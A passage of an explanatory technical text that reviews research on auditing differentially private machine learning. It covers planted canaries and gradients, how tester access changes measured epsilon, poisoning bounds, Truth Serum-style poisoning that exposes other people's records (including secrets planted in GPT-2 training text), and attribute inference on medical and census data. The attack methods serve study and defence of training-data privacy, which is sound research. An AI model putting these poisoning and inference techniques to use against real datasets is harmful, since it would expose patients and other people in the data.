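Here ŷ* is the model's prediction for the record, X is the matrix of training data, λ is again a penalty on large weights, I is the identity matrix, and W gives more weight to records for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The inverse matrix magnifies directions in which the data vary little, as ClipBKD does, but the formula also accounts for the model's error on the record. Lu and colleagues adjusted the record step by step to make the shift as large as possible while keeping the record no larger than the real ones.

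A naive Bayes model of patients estimates how common each diagnosis is, and the average and spread of each measurement among patients with that diagnosis. The private version uses a third of ε for each of these three sets of estimates. A planted record could shift an average by the maximum amount only if all the patients with that diagnosis were at one extreme of every measurement and the planted record was at the other. That is unrealistic, and Lu and colleagues generally found more leakage when they switched one record's diagnosis, which changes how common the diagnoses appear.

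The private random forest consists of decision trees whose questions don't depend on the data. Each training record ends up in one leaf of every tree, and the algorithm picks the leaf's label by a noisy majority vote. Changing one record's label matters most where the vote is close, for instance in a leaf with two ill patients and one healthy one. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the label of the most isolated record in the data, which was likely to share its leaves with few others.

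Earlier testers summarised each model with a single score. Lu and colleagues instead used a longer description, such as all of the model's weights, and trained a classifier to recognise which dataset the model was trained on. They trained 10,000 models on each dataset to choose the test and another 10,000 to measure its success, which is practical for simple learners but not for large networks. In some cases, the lower bound on ε came within a factor of two of the best possible. For random forests, it was nearly optimal up to ε = 2 and then levelled off, probably because the trees' average vote can take only a limited number of values.

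They also found that ClipBKD weakens as the data become more spherical (varying about equally in all directions). For DP-SGD, ClipBKD did better on CIFAR-10, but an attack that alters a real record to raise the model's loss did better on Fashion-MNIST. A tester who tries only one attack may get a low bound only because that attack doesn't suit the data.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives a more extreme example from language models. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with so little DP noise that the model predicted text about as well as it did without noise. When training used each example five times, the proved μ was about 572, while Dong and colleagues regard even a μ of 3 as basically non-private. Of the planted texts the researchers tried, only those that a language model had generated for the purpose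 gave a clear signal, so an audit using the others would have made a nearly worthless guarantee look adequate.

### The objection that nobody has such data

A developer could object that she can learn little about her product from these tests, because her records come from real patients and were not constructed from singular vectors. Jagielski and colleagues listed the realism of their planted records as an open question, and Lu and colleagues found that the leakage an attack can achieve depends on the dataset.

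The complaint does not apply to a test of the claimed ε, because a developer who states an ε guarantees it for every dataset, and the users of her software may have very different data from hers. She can offer a weaker guarantee that covers only a restricted class of datasets, but this is not DP in the usual sense, and someone has to check that each new dataset belongs to the class.

The complaint is valid for the risk to actual patients. Suppose a planted record shows that ε is at least 3 when the rest of the data are the hospital's own. We would then know how visible such a patient would be if she joined the data, but not how visible the existing patients are, and most of them are probably much better hidden. Still, some real patients may resemble the invented one. A leaking aortic valve can cause high systolic and low diastolic pressure, the combination in the example above, so a few patients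 in a large hospital may lie in the direction the tester would choose.

A low lower bound does not show that the true ε is low, so the developer, who has proved only an ε of 4, cannot treat 0.46 as her new ε.

### The same inequality as a defence

Attackers usually poison data to make a model misbehave. DP also limits this, because any one record, malicious or not, has little effect on a DP algorithm's output. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) worked out how much protection DP gives in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*.

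They describe the attacker's aim by a cost that is never negative and is lower the closer the model comes to what he wants. Let J(D) be the expected cost when the algorithm trains on the clean data D, averaged over its randomness. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k records, which gives a poisoned dataset D̃. If the algorithm satisfies DP with δ = 0, then

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof applies the definition of DP to the event that the cost exceeds some level a. Changing one record can reduce the probability of that event by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels a, so it can't fall by a larger factor. Repeating the argument for k records gives a maximum factor of e^(kε).

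Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's model to overlook a borderline patient who is flagged as ill in 50% of training runs on clean data. The attacker's cost is 1 if the model flags her and 0 if it doesn't. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned record can lower her chance of being flagged to no less than 45%, and ten records to no less than 18%. With fifty records, just 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000 patients, the bound allows a drop to 0.3%. With ε = 4, it allows a single record to lower her chance to 0.9%. At the values of ε common in deep learning, the theorem guarantees almost no protection against even one or two malicious records.

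If δ is positive, the limit can reach zero. In the example, the general formula of Ma and colleagues with δ = 1/100,000 gives a limit of zero after 86 records for ε = 0.1 and after four for ε = 4. DP alone then no longer rules out an attacker reaching zero, but the theorem doesn't show that an attacker could do so.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how close an attacker can get to this limit. One dataset described the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted a private logistic regression model with ε = 0.1 to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. By altering up to 100 records, the attacker lowered the expected cost below 0.69, the value for a model that is undecided about the ten patients. For 100 records, the theorem permits a reduction by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the attack achieved far less. Ma and colleagues suggest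 that their attack may be too weak, or that the theorem may overstate what an attacker can do because it ignores how the particular model learns. On artificial data, the attack became more effective as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and its cost moved closer to the theoretical limit.

### Why resistance to poisoning does not establish privacy

DP implies some resistance to poisoning, but an algorithm can resist poisoning without being private. Suppose the hospital publishes the median age of its patients, to the day. A few false records can move the median only a few places in the sorted list, so an attacker has little influence when many patients are close in age. But if the number of patients is odd, the published figure is the exact age of one of them. The calculation involves no randomness, so it does not satisfy DP for any finite ε.

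Developers can also make a model resist the planted records in an audit. Modi and colleagues added a filter for suspicious records to DP-SGD. After each pass through the data, it discards the five remaining records in each class whose gradients have the largest single component. Over 100 passes, this removes 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The lower bounds of 2.93 and 3.46 both fell to 0, and the models' accuracy on new images fell by less than one percentage point.

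Modi and colleagues showed that the filter doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each record's suspicion score depends only on that record and the privately trained model. They didn't prove a smaller ε, however, so the guarantee stayed at ε = 10. The filter removed the records that the audit was designed to detect, and a patient whose record looks ordinary enough to stay in the data has the same guarantee as before.

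Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered algorithm is more private than the theory predicts or existing audits miss some of its leakage. The filter reduced the measured leakage even on records they designed to evade it, which makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. With mislabelled digits as planted records, the filter lowered the bound from 2.45 to 0.69, so that test still detected some leakage.

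### Planted records that expose other people

In an audit, the tester plants records and measures how much the model leaks about them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) shows that planted records can also make a model leak someone else's record.

The attacker needs to plant records that make the model's output depend more on whether his target's record is in the data. Exact copies of her record, labels included, would not do this, because the model would be confident about her either way. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model that labels a patient by a majority vote of the three most similar records. Suppose the target is ill. The attacker plants two copies of her record, one labelled "ill" and one "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". If her own record is in the data, it joins the two exact copies and the vote is two to one for "ill". If it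 is not, the altered copy takes its place and the vote is two to one for "healthy". As long as nobody else's record is that close to hers, he can always tell from the vote whether her record is in the data.

Neural networks have no such exact tie to break, so Tramèr and colleagues planted several copies of the target with the same wrong label. The model learns to assign that label, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with an unusually strong influence. For one CIFAR-10 target, a picture of a ship, unpoisoned models gave the correct label at least 99.99% confidence if they had trained on the picture and at least 99.98% if they had not. With 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% with the original in the training data and from 0% to 2.4% without it. Any confidence above 2.4% then showed that the model had trained on the original.

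They attacked 250 randomly chosen images with a version of LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, eight mislabelled copies per target raised the share of members found from 7% to 59%. Exposure changed most for the images that had been safest. Among the 5% that were hardest to attack, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. An attacker who can add a few records can therefore make a patient with an ordinary record as exposed as one with a rare disease. This weakens the objection that worst-case tests concern only unusual data, since the added records can make an ordinary record unusual.

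Poisoning also increased other kinds of leakage. To infer a person's gender in a census dataset, the attacker planted mislabelled copies of the person's record, with equal numbers for each possible gender. With 16 copies, the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 1% to 30%. Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit secrets in the training text of small GPT-2 models. Planting 64 misleading passages and choosing the text before the secret cut the median number of guesses needed to find it from 9,018 to 230.

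When two hospitals pool their data to train a model, one could also try to expose all of the other's patients at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 with two parties holding equal shares of the data. The malicious party gave all its images the same label. When identifying half of the other party's members, the attacker had a false positive rate of 24% without poisoning and 3% with it. Cryptographic protocols that let the hospitals train a joint model without showing each other their records would not prevent this, because the malicious hospital can follow the protocol while supplying mislabeled data.

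Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple defence that caps each image's loss during training. A moderate cap made the targeted poisoning much less effective, but ordinary membership inference worked nearly as well as before. A far stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even with this cap, poisoning could triple the attack's success at low false positive rates.

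DP covers this situation without any extra assumption. The planted records are in the training data whether or not the target's record is, so the two datasets still differ in one record. The full guarantee therefore applies to the target, with no factor of k, however many records the attacker plants. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can find at most 0.74% of members, with or without poisoning. With ε = 4, the limit is 5.5%.

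The 59% that Tramèr and colleagues measured would be impossible for any ε below about 6.4, apart from sampling error. They trained their models without DP and argue that DP would prevent the attack. It would for small values of ε, but at ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so a developer could not rely on it to stop the attack.

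## How the tester's access changes the result

The same training procedure can yield very different lower bounds on ε, depending on what the tester can see and change. An insurer who can only query the hospital's model sees just its answers. If several hospitals use federated learning, training a model together by exchanging gradients, a participant may see every update and can submit any gradient.

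The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the noisy sum from every training step. It would hold even if the clipped vectors in that sum were not gradients of real records, and it allows any starting weights, learning rate and other records in the data. A tester with less access than this attacker usually measures less leakage than the proof allows, either because hiding the training steps protects the people in the data or because the tester has not found the best attack.

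### From queries to full control

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) audited DP-SGD at six levels of access, using small neural networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and shopping records.

In one experiment, the weakest tester could only query the finished model and used the loss attack on an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 4, the tester guessed that the record had been used in training for 1.7% of the models trained with it and 0.2% of those trained without it. The ratio of these rates gives an estimated ε of about 2.1, but with 1,000 trials, the confidence limits reduce the lower bound on ε to 0.31.

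A tester who can plant a record does better. He trains his own models on similar data, then gradually alters an ordinary record to raise their loss on it. The hospital's model should then do badly on this record unless it has trained on it. When the tester could also see every intermediate model, he did only slightly better than with the finished model alone. He gained more by planting a new record before each training step, computed to change the model's loss on a separate record he kept for testing.

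A tester who controls a gradient doesn't need a record. He finds the weights that training changes least, adds a gradient that pushes half of them up and half down, and checks each update for this pattern.

The most powerful tester also chooses the rest of the data. He labels random inputs with the untrained model's own predictions, so their gradients are close to zero. The noise in DP-SGD would soon change the weights and make those gradients larger, so he sets the learning rate to zero. The resulting model is useless, but the privacy guarantee must hold for it too.

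| What the tester sees | What he controls | Measured ε and proved ε |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of the finished model | Nothing; he tests an ordinary record | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Every intermediate model | One planted record | 0.25 of 2 (shopping records) |
| Every intermediate model | A new planted record at each step | 0.37 of 2 (shopping records) |
| Every intermediate model | One gradient at each step | 0.3 of 1 |
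| Every intermediate model | One gradient at each step, all other records and the learning rate | 3.6 of 4 |

The jump to 3.6 is partly due to more repetitions, not just better access. Nasr and colleagues repeated the test with full control a million times and the others only 1,000 times. For an algorithm with a Gaussian trade-off curve and a true ε of 4.4, even the best possible attack would typically give a bound of only about 1.4 if the tester used 1,000 models per dataset and assumed nothing about the curve.

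The result for full control shows that the proof is nearly tight, so nobody can prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker observer. Nasr and colleagues also used the smaller bounds to suggest which assumptions would help to prove a smaller ε. They found that the finished model leaked almost as much as the whole sequence of models, and they doubted that assuming natural data would make much difference. They thought it more promising to assume that attackers can submit records but not gradients. These suggestions depended on the attacks they had tried, and stronger attacks have since produced different results.

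### Almost reaching the proved ε on natural data

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured a lower bound close to the proved ε without choosing the other records. Their tester sees every update and inserts a canary gradient that has the full length C in one coordinate and is zero in all the others. He reads off that coordinate from each noisy update. In a large network, the other records usually have little effect on any single coordinate, so his score, after rescaling, is close to a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 if the canary is present or 0 if it isn't.

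Each training step gives the tester new scores with and without the canary, so the audit needs only two training runs instead of thousands. The tester estimates how much one step leaks, then uses a privacy accountant to calculate the leakage of the whole run. The tester also uses the known shape of the trade-off curve to convert error rates into ε. In a test on worst-case data, this conversion gave a tight bound from 1,000 observations, compared with 100 million without it.

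The table gives the lower bounds at 95% confidence. The "random" dataset consists of meaningless pixels and labels, and the last column shows the audit's results without any assumption about the shape of the curve.

| Proved ε | CIFAR-10 | Shopping records | Random | CIFAR-10, no assumed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 3.14 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 7.14 | 3.63 |
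| 16 | 11.14 | 12.42 | 13.14 | 5.25 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack of 2021 gave a lower bound on ε of less than 1, when the proved ε was 8. The new bounds are much higher and are similar across datasets. Lu and colleagues had suggested that leakage depends on the dataset. Nasr and colleagues attribute that finding mostly to weaker attacks, because a tester who can insert gradients does about equally well on any data.

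The figures are subject to selection bias because the team chose thresholds after seeing the scores, a problem that Dorseuil and colleagues later corrected. The team also usually included the canary in every training step, so those audits tested the clipping and the noise but not the random choice of batches.

A tester who sees every update can do almost as well by planting an image as by planting a gradient. Nasr and colleagues designed images whose gradients had as little as possible in common with the average gradient of the real data. On a Wide ResNet, a large image-recognition network, the resulting lower bounds on ε nearly matched the proved ε up to about 10, but on a smaller convolutional network they fell well short. So for some networks, restricting attackers to planting records offers less protection than the 2021 results suggested.

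Hiding the training steps from the tester made a much bigger difference. The team trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it, and looked only at the finished models. At a proved ε of 8, the bound was about 1.6 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, lower for the other natural datasets and networks, and zero for random data. The Wide ResNet was also the most accurate of these models, which suggests that a planted image has a detectable effect only on a model that has learned its data well.

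Clipping alone did little to hide the planted image. When the team trained without noise, the same test on finished models gave bounds between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping cap. The highest bound the test could give was 44.

### When only the finished model is visible

Most developers release only the finished model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, obtained bounds much higher than 1.6 from the finished model by choosing the starting weights. They trained a model without privacy on data similar to the private data, then started private training from its weights. Such a model already fits ordinary records, so their gradients are small, while a planted blank image still has a large gradient. On MNIST, five passes of this preparatory training reduced the average gradient length at the first private step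 from 1.00 to 0.51.

The table compares these prepared weights with random ones. In both cases, every model in an audit started from the same weights.

| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, prepared start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

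Each figure is the average of five audits with 200 models each. An audit with so few models can hardly detect a small ε, which partly explains the low bounds in the upper rows. But Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose thresholds after seeing the scores, which can inflate a bound. With only 1,000 training records, the bounds at a proved ε of 10 rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, because there were fewer other records to hide the planted one.

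The prepared start is plausible, because a public model that the hospital fine-tunes may already fit typical patients well. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also retrained only the last layer of a public network. At a proved ε of 10, the bound was 9.3 in their detailed results and 8.3 in their introduction. Starting that layer from random weights gave an only slightly lower bound.

In all these experiments, each batch contained the whole dataset, so the planted record took part in every step. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) showed why this matters. The tester chooses all the canary gradients before training begins. Each one has its full length C in the same coordinate, and after the last step the tester measures how far the corresponding weight has moved.

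Suppose C = 1, σ = 16 and training takes 256 steps. Ignoring the learning rate and the other records, each step moves the weight by 1 if the canary is present and adds noise with a standard deviation of 16. Over the whole run, the canary moves the weight by 256. The noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so its standard deviation is 16 × 16, also 256, and the ratio of the two is μ = 1. A tester who saw every step could do no better than one who saw only the final weight, because the best way to combine 256 equally informative scores is to add them, and training already does that.

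The experiments agreed with this calculation. On two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the measured ε matched the proved value even though the tester saw only the finished model. In a network with just 68 parameters, the gradients of other records interfered with a randomly chosen weight, but the tester got nearly tight results by first simulating the training and choosing the weight that moved least. Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the steps gives no extra privacy to a record that takes part in every step.

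### Canaries for language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a tester plants an ordinary sentence as the canary, the model may already predict it well from earlier training, and similar sentences in the other records have much the same effect as the canary. The model's loss on the sentence may then be almost as low without the canary as with it. Using a token that appears in no other training record avoids this problem, because the model can learn to predict that token only from the canary, much as only the canary gradient strongly affects its chosen coordinate.

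In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 with DP-SGD on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations. Many tokens in the model's vocabulary never occurred in PersonaChat, and the researchers used such tokens to audit the model. They measured an ε of about 2 from the finished models, while the proved values were between 8 and 26. They left the search for the best canary to later research.

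In 2025, Panda and colleagues proposed canaries made of token pairs. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, each of the two tokens occurs exactly once in the fine-tuning data, but the pair never does. The model gets some training on both tokens, but only the canary can train it to predict the second after the first.

In the 2026 paper's test on Gemma 3, only canaries written by a language model gave a clear signal. The researchers kept only texts whose endings had a perplexity between 28 and 110, a range that had worked well in earlier experiments. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. At a perplexity of 28, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Rare tokens are not always enough, so auditors of a language model may need to try several kinds of canary.

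### Extra privacy or a missing attack

There is a theoretical reason to think that hiding the steps can protect patients. For some models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, proofs show that the ε of the finished model stops growing after enough steps, while the standard ε, which assumes the steps are visible, grows without limit. These proofs do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

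Cebere and colleagues looked for a similar effect in neural networks by inserting the canary gradient less often. Suppose it still enters 256 steps, as in the example above, but training takes 6,400 steps, so it appears in every 25th. Someone who sees every step can ignore the ones without the canary and still reach μ = 1. In the finished model, the canary has still moved the weight by 256, but the standard deviation of the noise has grown to 16 × 80, or 1,280. So μ falls to 0.2, and at δ = 1/100,000, ε is about 0.7 instead of 4.4. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the measured ε also fell below the proved value, and it fell further when the canary appeared in every 25th step than when it appeared in every fifth.

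This calculation assumes that the canary does not influence the gradients of other records in later steps. A proof cannot rely on that assumption, because a change in one early step may alter the rest of a neural network's training. Cebere and colleagues constructed an extreme case with a single weight and a canary that enters only the first step. Every later batch pushes the weight further up if it is above a threshold after that step, and further down otherwise. When the batches were large relative to the noise, the final weight leaked as much as the first step had, so hiding the later steps did not improve privacy. When the batches were small relative to the noise, the noise partly erased the canary's effect. The measured ε settled at a lower level, but it did not approach zero as it would have if the later gradients had been constant.

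*It's Our Loss* (2024) independently concluded that hiding the steps need not help when the loss isn't convex. According to Cebere and colleagues, its construction implicitly assumes large batches, so it does not rule out extra privacy for small ones.

Steinke and colleagues estimated how much privacy hiding the steps might add in practice. They assumed a linear loss, for which a record's gradient stays the same throughout training and does not affect the others. If each step includes the canary with probability q, the number of times it appears in T steps follows a binomial distribution. With C = 1, the tester has to distinguish

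Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where N(0, σ²T) is Gaussian noise with variance σ²T. The exact ε for a linear loss follows from these two distributions. For a neural network it is only an estimate, but none of their audits of realistic training exceeded it.

| Model | Batch size | Proved ε | Linear estimate | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
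| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For Gemma 2, smaller batches more than tripled the proved ε but hardly changed the linear estimate or the measured ε. This suggests that much of the increase in the proved ε matters only to someone who can see the training steps, which is some evidence that hiding them adds privacy. It fits the finding by Cebere and colleagues that hiding the steps helps most when batches are small.

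However, an attack that is too weak could also return about 2 in every row, whatever the true leakage. The measured values are at most about a third of the linear estimate, so a better attack could raise them considerably. For example, the experiments with prepared starting weights raised the bound on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 4.96 without changing the proved ε or letting the tester see any intermediate steps.

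Steinke and colleagues also found examples in which hiding the steps does not help, because the finished model leaks as much as the whole training run. In one, an artificial penalty term copies the content of each weight into the next weight at every step and multiplies it by a large number. The new noise is tiny by comparison, so the finished weights preserve a record of every step. Another example uses a specially designed model and maliciously chosen training data instead of a penalty term. A more ordinary penalty on large weights can also push ε slightly above the linear estimate. In a training run of three steps, ε was at least 2.274, while the estimate was 2.222.

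Any proof of a smaller ε for finished models must therefore exclude such cases, for example by restricting the model or the data. Cebere and colleagues consider it unlikely that one real record could both produce the worst possible gradients and steer all other records' gradients in the worst possible way. Whether this can happen in commonly used networks is still an open question.

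## Attribute inference: what the attack learns and how it is scored

An employer who already knows that a woman was a patient doesn't need membership inference, but he can use the hospital's model to guess an attribute he doesn't know, such as her diagnosis or a genetic variant. Even if he guesses right, it is hard to tell whether the model leaked anything from her record, because someone who knows the population well can guess many attributes without a model.

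### Trying each value in turn

The attack became known through a 2014 study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies widely and depends partly on a patient's genes. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that predicted the right dose from a patient's medical details and genetic markers. Their attacker knew the patient's dose and some of her details, and tried to infer one of her genetic markers.

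Yeom and colleagues set out the procedure in a general form. The attacker completes the patient's record with each possible value t of the unknown attribute and asks the model for its prediction. He subtracts each prediction from the true outcome y, which he knows, and chooses the value of t that maximises

Pr[t] · f(y − prediction for t).

Pr[t] is how common the value is in the population, and f gives the probability density of an error of that size. Developers often publish their model's typical error, so the attacker can take f to be a normal distribution with that spread.

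Suppose a marker has a common and a rare variant. For a patient with this woman's other details, the model predicts 40 mg a week with the common variant and 25 mg with the rare one, with a typical error of 10 mg. She takes 27 mg. An error of 2 mg is about 2.3 times as likely as an error of 13 mg, so her dose is evidence for the rare variant. If 60% of patients have the common variant, the attacker guesses that she has the rare one. If 75% have the common variant, he guesses that she has it too, because the prior odds of three to one outweigh the evidence from her dose.

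If the model predicts a class instead of a number, the attacker replaces f with the model's confidence in the class he knows to be correct.

### Two ways to keep score

Yeom and colleagues define two scores for this attack, both based on the attacker's success rate on people in the training data. The first subtracts the attacker's success rate on other people from the same population. The second subtracts the success rate of someone who has no model and makes the best guess from the known attributes. Earlier researchers had mostly used comparisons of the second kind.

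An example shows the difference. Suppose a fifth of the population smokes, and a hospital's model correctly estimates the risk of lung cancer as 10% for smokers and 0.5% for everyone else. An insurer knows which of its customers have lung cancer and wants to know which of those smoke. For each of them, it compares 0.2 × 10% (smoker) with 0.8 × 0.5% (non-smoker). The first product is five times as large, so the insurer guesses "smoker" and is right for five in six of them. Its guesses are equally accurate whether or not the customers' records were in the training data, so the first score is zero.

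The second score depends on what he knew before, even when the model and its training data are the same. If he had never heard that smoking causes cancer, he would have guessed "non-smoker" every time and been right for one customer in six, so the score is 0.67. If he already knew the two risks, the score is zero.

Suppose the model has also memorised some of its patients, and the insurer is right about 90% of the customers with cancer whose records were in the training data. The first score rises to 0.07, which measures the privacy those customers lost by taking part. For the insurer who knew nothing about smoking, the second score is 0.73, but most of that comes from a medical fact that applies to everyone.

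Yeom and colleagues prefer the first score for this reason. In their formal definition of the second score, the person without the model knows the population's statistics exactly. Having the model therefore can't improve on that person's guesses about people outside the training data, so the second score can never exceed the first. Real attackers know less, and for them the second score also rises when they learn something true about people in general from the model.

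An attacker can raise the first score by deliberately guessing wrong about anyone he believes was not in the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it must be able to infer membership, which is itself a loss of privacy.

A more serious limitation is that the first score can be close to zero when everyone is badly exposed. Yeom and colleagues worked this out for an attribute with two equally common values. Let τ be how far the model's prediction moves when the attribute changes, and let σ_in and σ_out be the typical errors on people inside and outside the training data. If the errors follow normal distributions, the first score is

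Φ(τ/(2σ_in)) − Φ(τ/(2σ_out)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With typical errors of 1 and 2, the score is 0.02 for τ = 0.2, 0.15 for τ = 2 and 0.006 for τ = 10. When τ is small, the attacker is almost reduced to tossing a coin. When it is large, he is right about nearly everyone, so taking part makes little difference.

Using data from 4,819 warfarin patients, Yeom and colleagues found that the first score for the genetic markers rose as the model overfitted, but stayed below the advantage of membership inference. On Netflix film ratings, none of their attacks could effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film.

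Another attack runs membership inference on the record completed with each possible value. The attacker keeps the values for which the answer is "in" and picks the most common of them. On the warfarin data, this worked better than the direct attack. This attack tests for traces of the patient's own record, whereas the direct attack mostly relies on the link between genes and dose, which holds for every patient.

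The choice of score also changes the conclusion of the original warfarin study. Fredrikson and colleagues compared their attacker with someone who knew only how common each variant was. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, notes that they also ran the attack on patients held out of the training data. With those patients as the baseline, the attack's improvement falls from 22% to 3%. Francis concludes that the study was wrong about the model's privacy risk. He is right if the risk means what patients lost by letting researchers train on their records, but the small difference also means that the attack worked almost as well on patients whose records were not used for training.

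### Imputation with and without the model

Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled gaps in surveys by imputation, which means guessing a missing attribute from the known ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much a trained model improves these guesses.

They built two datasets for the purpose. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 survey, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50,000 records.

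About 28% of the Texas patients are Hispanic, so someone who always guesses "not Hispanic" is right 72% of the time. Three of the earlier attacks that query the model did worse, with accuracies between 58% and 64%. The best attack reached 74%, but it multiplied the model's confidence by an imputed probability, and its results were similar to those of imputation alone.

Accuracy over all patients is a poor measure of harm when the sensitive value is rare. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 training records with the ethnicity removed and asked for the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. They scored the attack by precision, the share of those 100 who were Hispanic, which would be 0.28 for random picks.

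For imputation, the attacker trained a neural network on complete records of his own. The black-box attacker marked each patient as Hispanic and checked the model's confidence in the procedure the patient actually had.

The white-box attack was new. The attacker takes records whose ethnicity he knows, marks them all as Hispanic and runs them through the network. He finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates Hispanic patients' records from the others. He then marks each target record as Hispanic and treats high activity in those neurons as a sign that the label is correct.

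The table gives the precision for attackers with different numbers of complete records from the same population. "Combined" attacks use a decision tree to merge the model's signal with imputation.

| Attack | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box, alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Black-box, combined | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
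| White-box, alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| White-box, combined | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation was worse than picking patients at random, but an attacker who could also see the model's neurons was right in about half of his picks. The model made up for most of what he didn't know about the population. The model's answers to queries were useless by themselves, so a hospital could have prevented most of the gain from these particular attacks by keeping the parameters secret.

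The pattern was more extreme on Census19, where the attacker looked for the 6% of people recorded as Asian. With 5,000 known records, imputation reached a precision of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the white-box attack alone. With 500 records, imputation's precision dropped to 0.25, but the white-box attack still reached 0.82.

A biased sample also weakens imputation. When the attacker's 5,000 records came only from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where fewer people are Hispanic, imputation's precision fell from 0.62 to 0.44. The white-box attack alone stayed at 0.49.

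Jayaraman and Evans then checked whether the exposed patients could have protected themselves by staying out of the training data. They looked for patients whom imputation would have labelled non-Hispanic but whose records strongly activated the ten neurons. They found 76 on average, of whom 39 were Hispanic. When they removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other Hispanic patients had become exposed. Removing the records hardly changed the attack's overall precision.

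### The same attacks on private models

The researchers repeated the white-box attacks on models they trained with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. On the Texas data, the noise reduced the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but it did not clearly reduce the attack's precision. With 50 known records, the combined attack's precision was 0.52, compared with 0.50 without DP.

On Census19, the private model was as accurate as the ordinary one, and the white-box attack alone did slightly better against it. With 50 known records, the attack's precision rose from 0.67 to 0.76. The ten chosen neurons were more closely correlated with the sensitive value in the private model, which Jayaraman and Evans suggest may have been an accidental effect of the noise. Precision varied between runs by almost as much as it rose, so the increase may not be reliable, but the results showed no sign of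 protection.

These results are consistent with the guarantee. Against the private Texas model, the white-box attack had a precision of 0.49 on training patients and 0.48 on other patients, so the equivalent of the first score is 0.01. An attacker with 50 known records reached a precision of 0.46 with the model and 0.24 without it, so the equivalent of the second score is 0.22. DP limits only the first score, because it bounds how much one person's information can change the model. A model trained without that person would have learned nearly the same facts about Hispanic patients in Texas.

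### Whether learning a pattern violates privacy

An insurer who correctly guesses that a customer smokes can raise her premium whether or not her record was in the data. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in 2016 that statistical inference about a person is not a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans summarise his position as saying that statistical inference is just science. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues took the same side in their 2021 essay *Statistical Inference Is Not a Privacy Violation*. The case for this view is that a person could not prevent such an inference by withholding her own record, and that a rule against such inferences would also forbid discovering that smoking causes cancer.

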